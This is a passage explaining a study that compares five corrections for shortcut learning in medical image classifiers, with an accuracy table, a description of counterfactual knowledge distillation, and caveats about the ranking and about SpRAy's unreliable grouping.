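Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under conditions meant to resemble medical practice. They ran nine tests on five datasets, four of which had two versions. In most tests, the classifier had only 800 training pictures and 200 for choosing between versions of the model. The misleading link held for 98% of the pictures in at least one class, which left eight training pictures in each of the smallest groups.

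The most successful correction was counterfactual knowledge distillation. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the picture's true class has changed. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat a bold watermark as a sign of smiling. The generator makes the watermark bolder on a picture of a serious face, and the classifier changes its answer to "smiling". The teacher sees that the face is still serious, so the altered picture joins the training set with the label "not smiling", supplying the missing combination of a serious face and a bold watermark.

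The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups in each dataset. The middle column averages the nine tests. The last column is for pictures of ovarian follicles. The classifier had to tell growing follicles from dormant ones and relied on their size, which was already linked to follicle type in the data.

| Correction | All nine tests | Follicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 72.5% |
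| Retrain the last layer on equal groups | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| Give more weight to groups with high error | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Remove the shortcut's direction | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 83.9% |

The last three methods use explanations of the network, and they generally beat the two that don't. Counterfactual knowledge distillation came first in six of the nine tests and second in two. In the ninth, on breast cancer tissue from two hospitals, it brought no improvement. Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, because judging the altered pictures would have required an expert in tissue samples.

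There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. Bender helped invent the winning method, and both researchers have published on it. A second network, trained on balanced pictures, replaced the expert as teacher, so the method benefited from data that engineers with a biased collection wouldn't have. In most tests, a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures. Retraining the last layer normally uses pictures the network hasn't seen, but here it had to use ones the network had already seen. In most tests the network already classified these almost perfectly, so there was little left to learn from them.

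The other four corrections also require knowing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these pictures with SpRAy, the program that sorts heat maps into groups. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, but it produced no usable groups when the shortcut was the sex of the person in the photograph. In one test with watermarks, SpRAy put 30 pictures into what should have been a rare group, and only six belonged there. Sometimes it picked up a different pattern, such as a black bar across a few tissue images.

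Automatic clustering almost always failed, so the researchers drew even the usable groups by hand after trying many settings. They already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results. Mistakes in the groups can also make the classifier worse than it was without correction. On the follicles, penalising sensitivity to the shortcut raised the average to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

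Choosing the best version of a corrected network was also hard, because most datasets had only two pictures from each of the smallest groups for comparing versions. Accuracy on such a group could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and some versions probably looked excellent by chance.

The follicle results suggest that a reviewer's finding may be most useful for fixing the data. That dataset had at least 93 training pictures in every group, and retraining the last layer on equal numbers from each group did nearly as well on average as counterfactual knowledge distillation, and better on the worst group (70.8% compared with 66.7%). But someone first had to notice that the classifier relied on size and sort the pictures accordingly. A reviewer who could spot that reliance in a rule would give engineers what they need for this retraining, which is one of the simplest repairs, and would tell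 them which pictures to collect if a group was too small.
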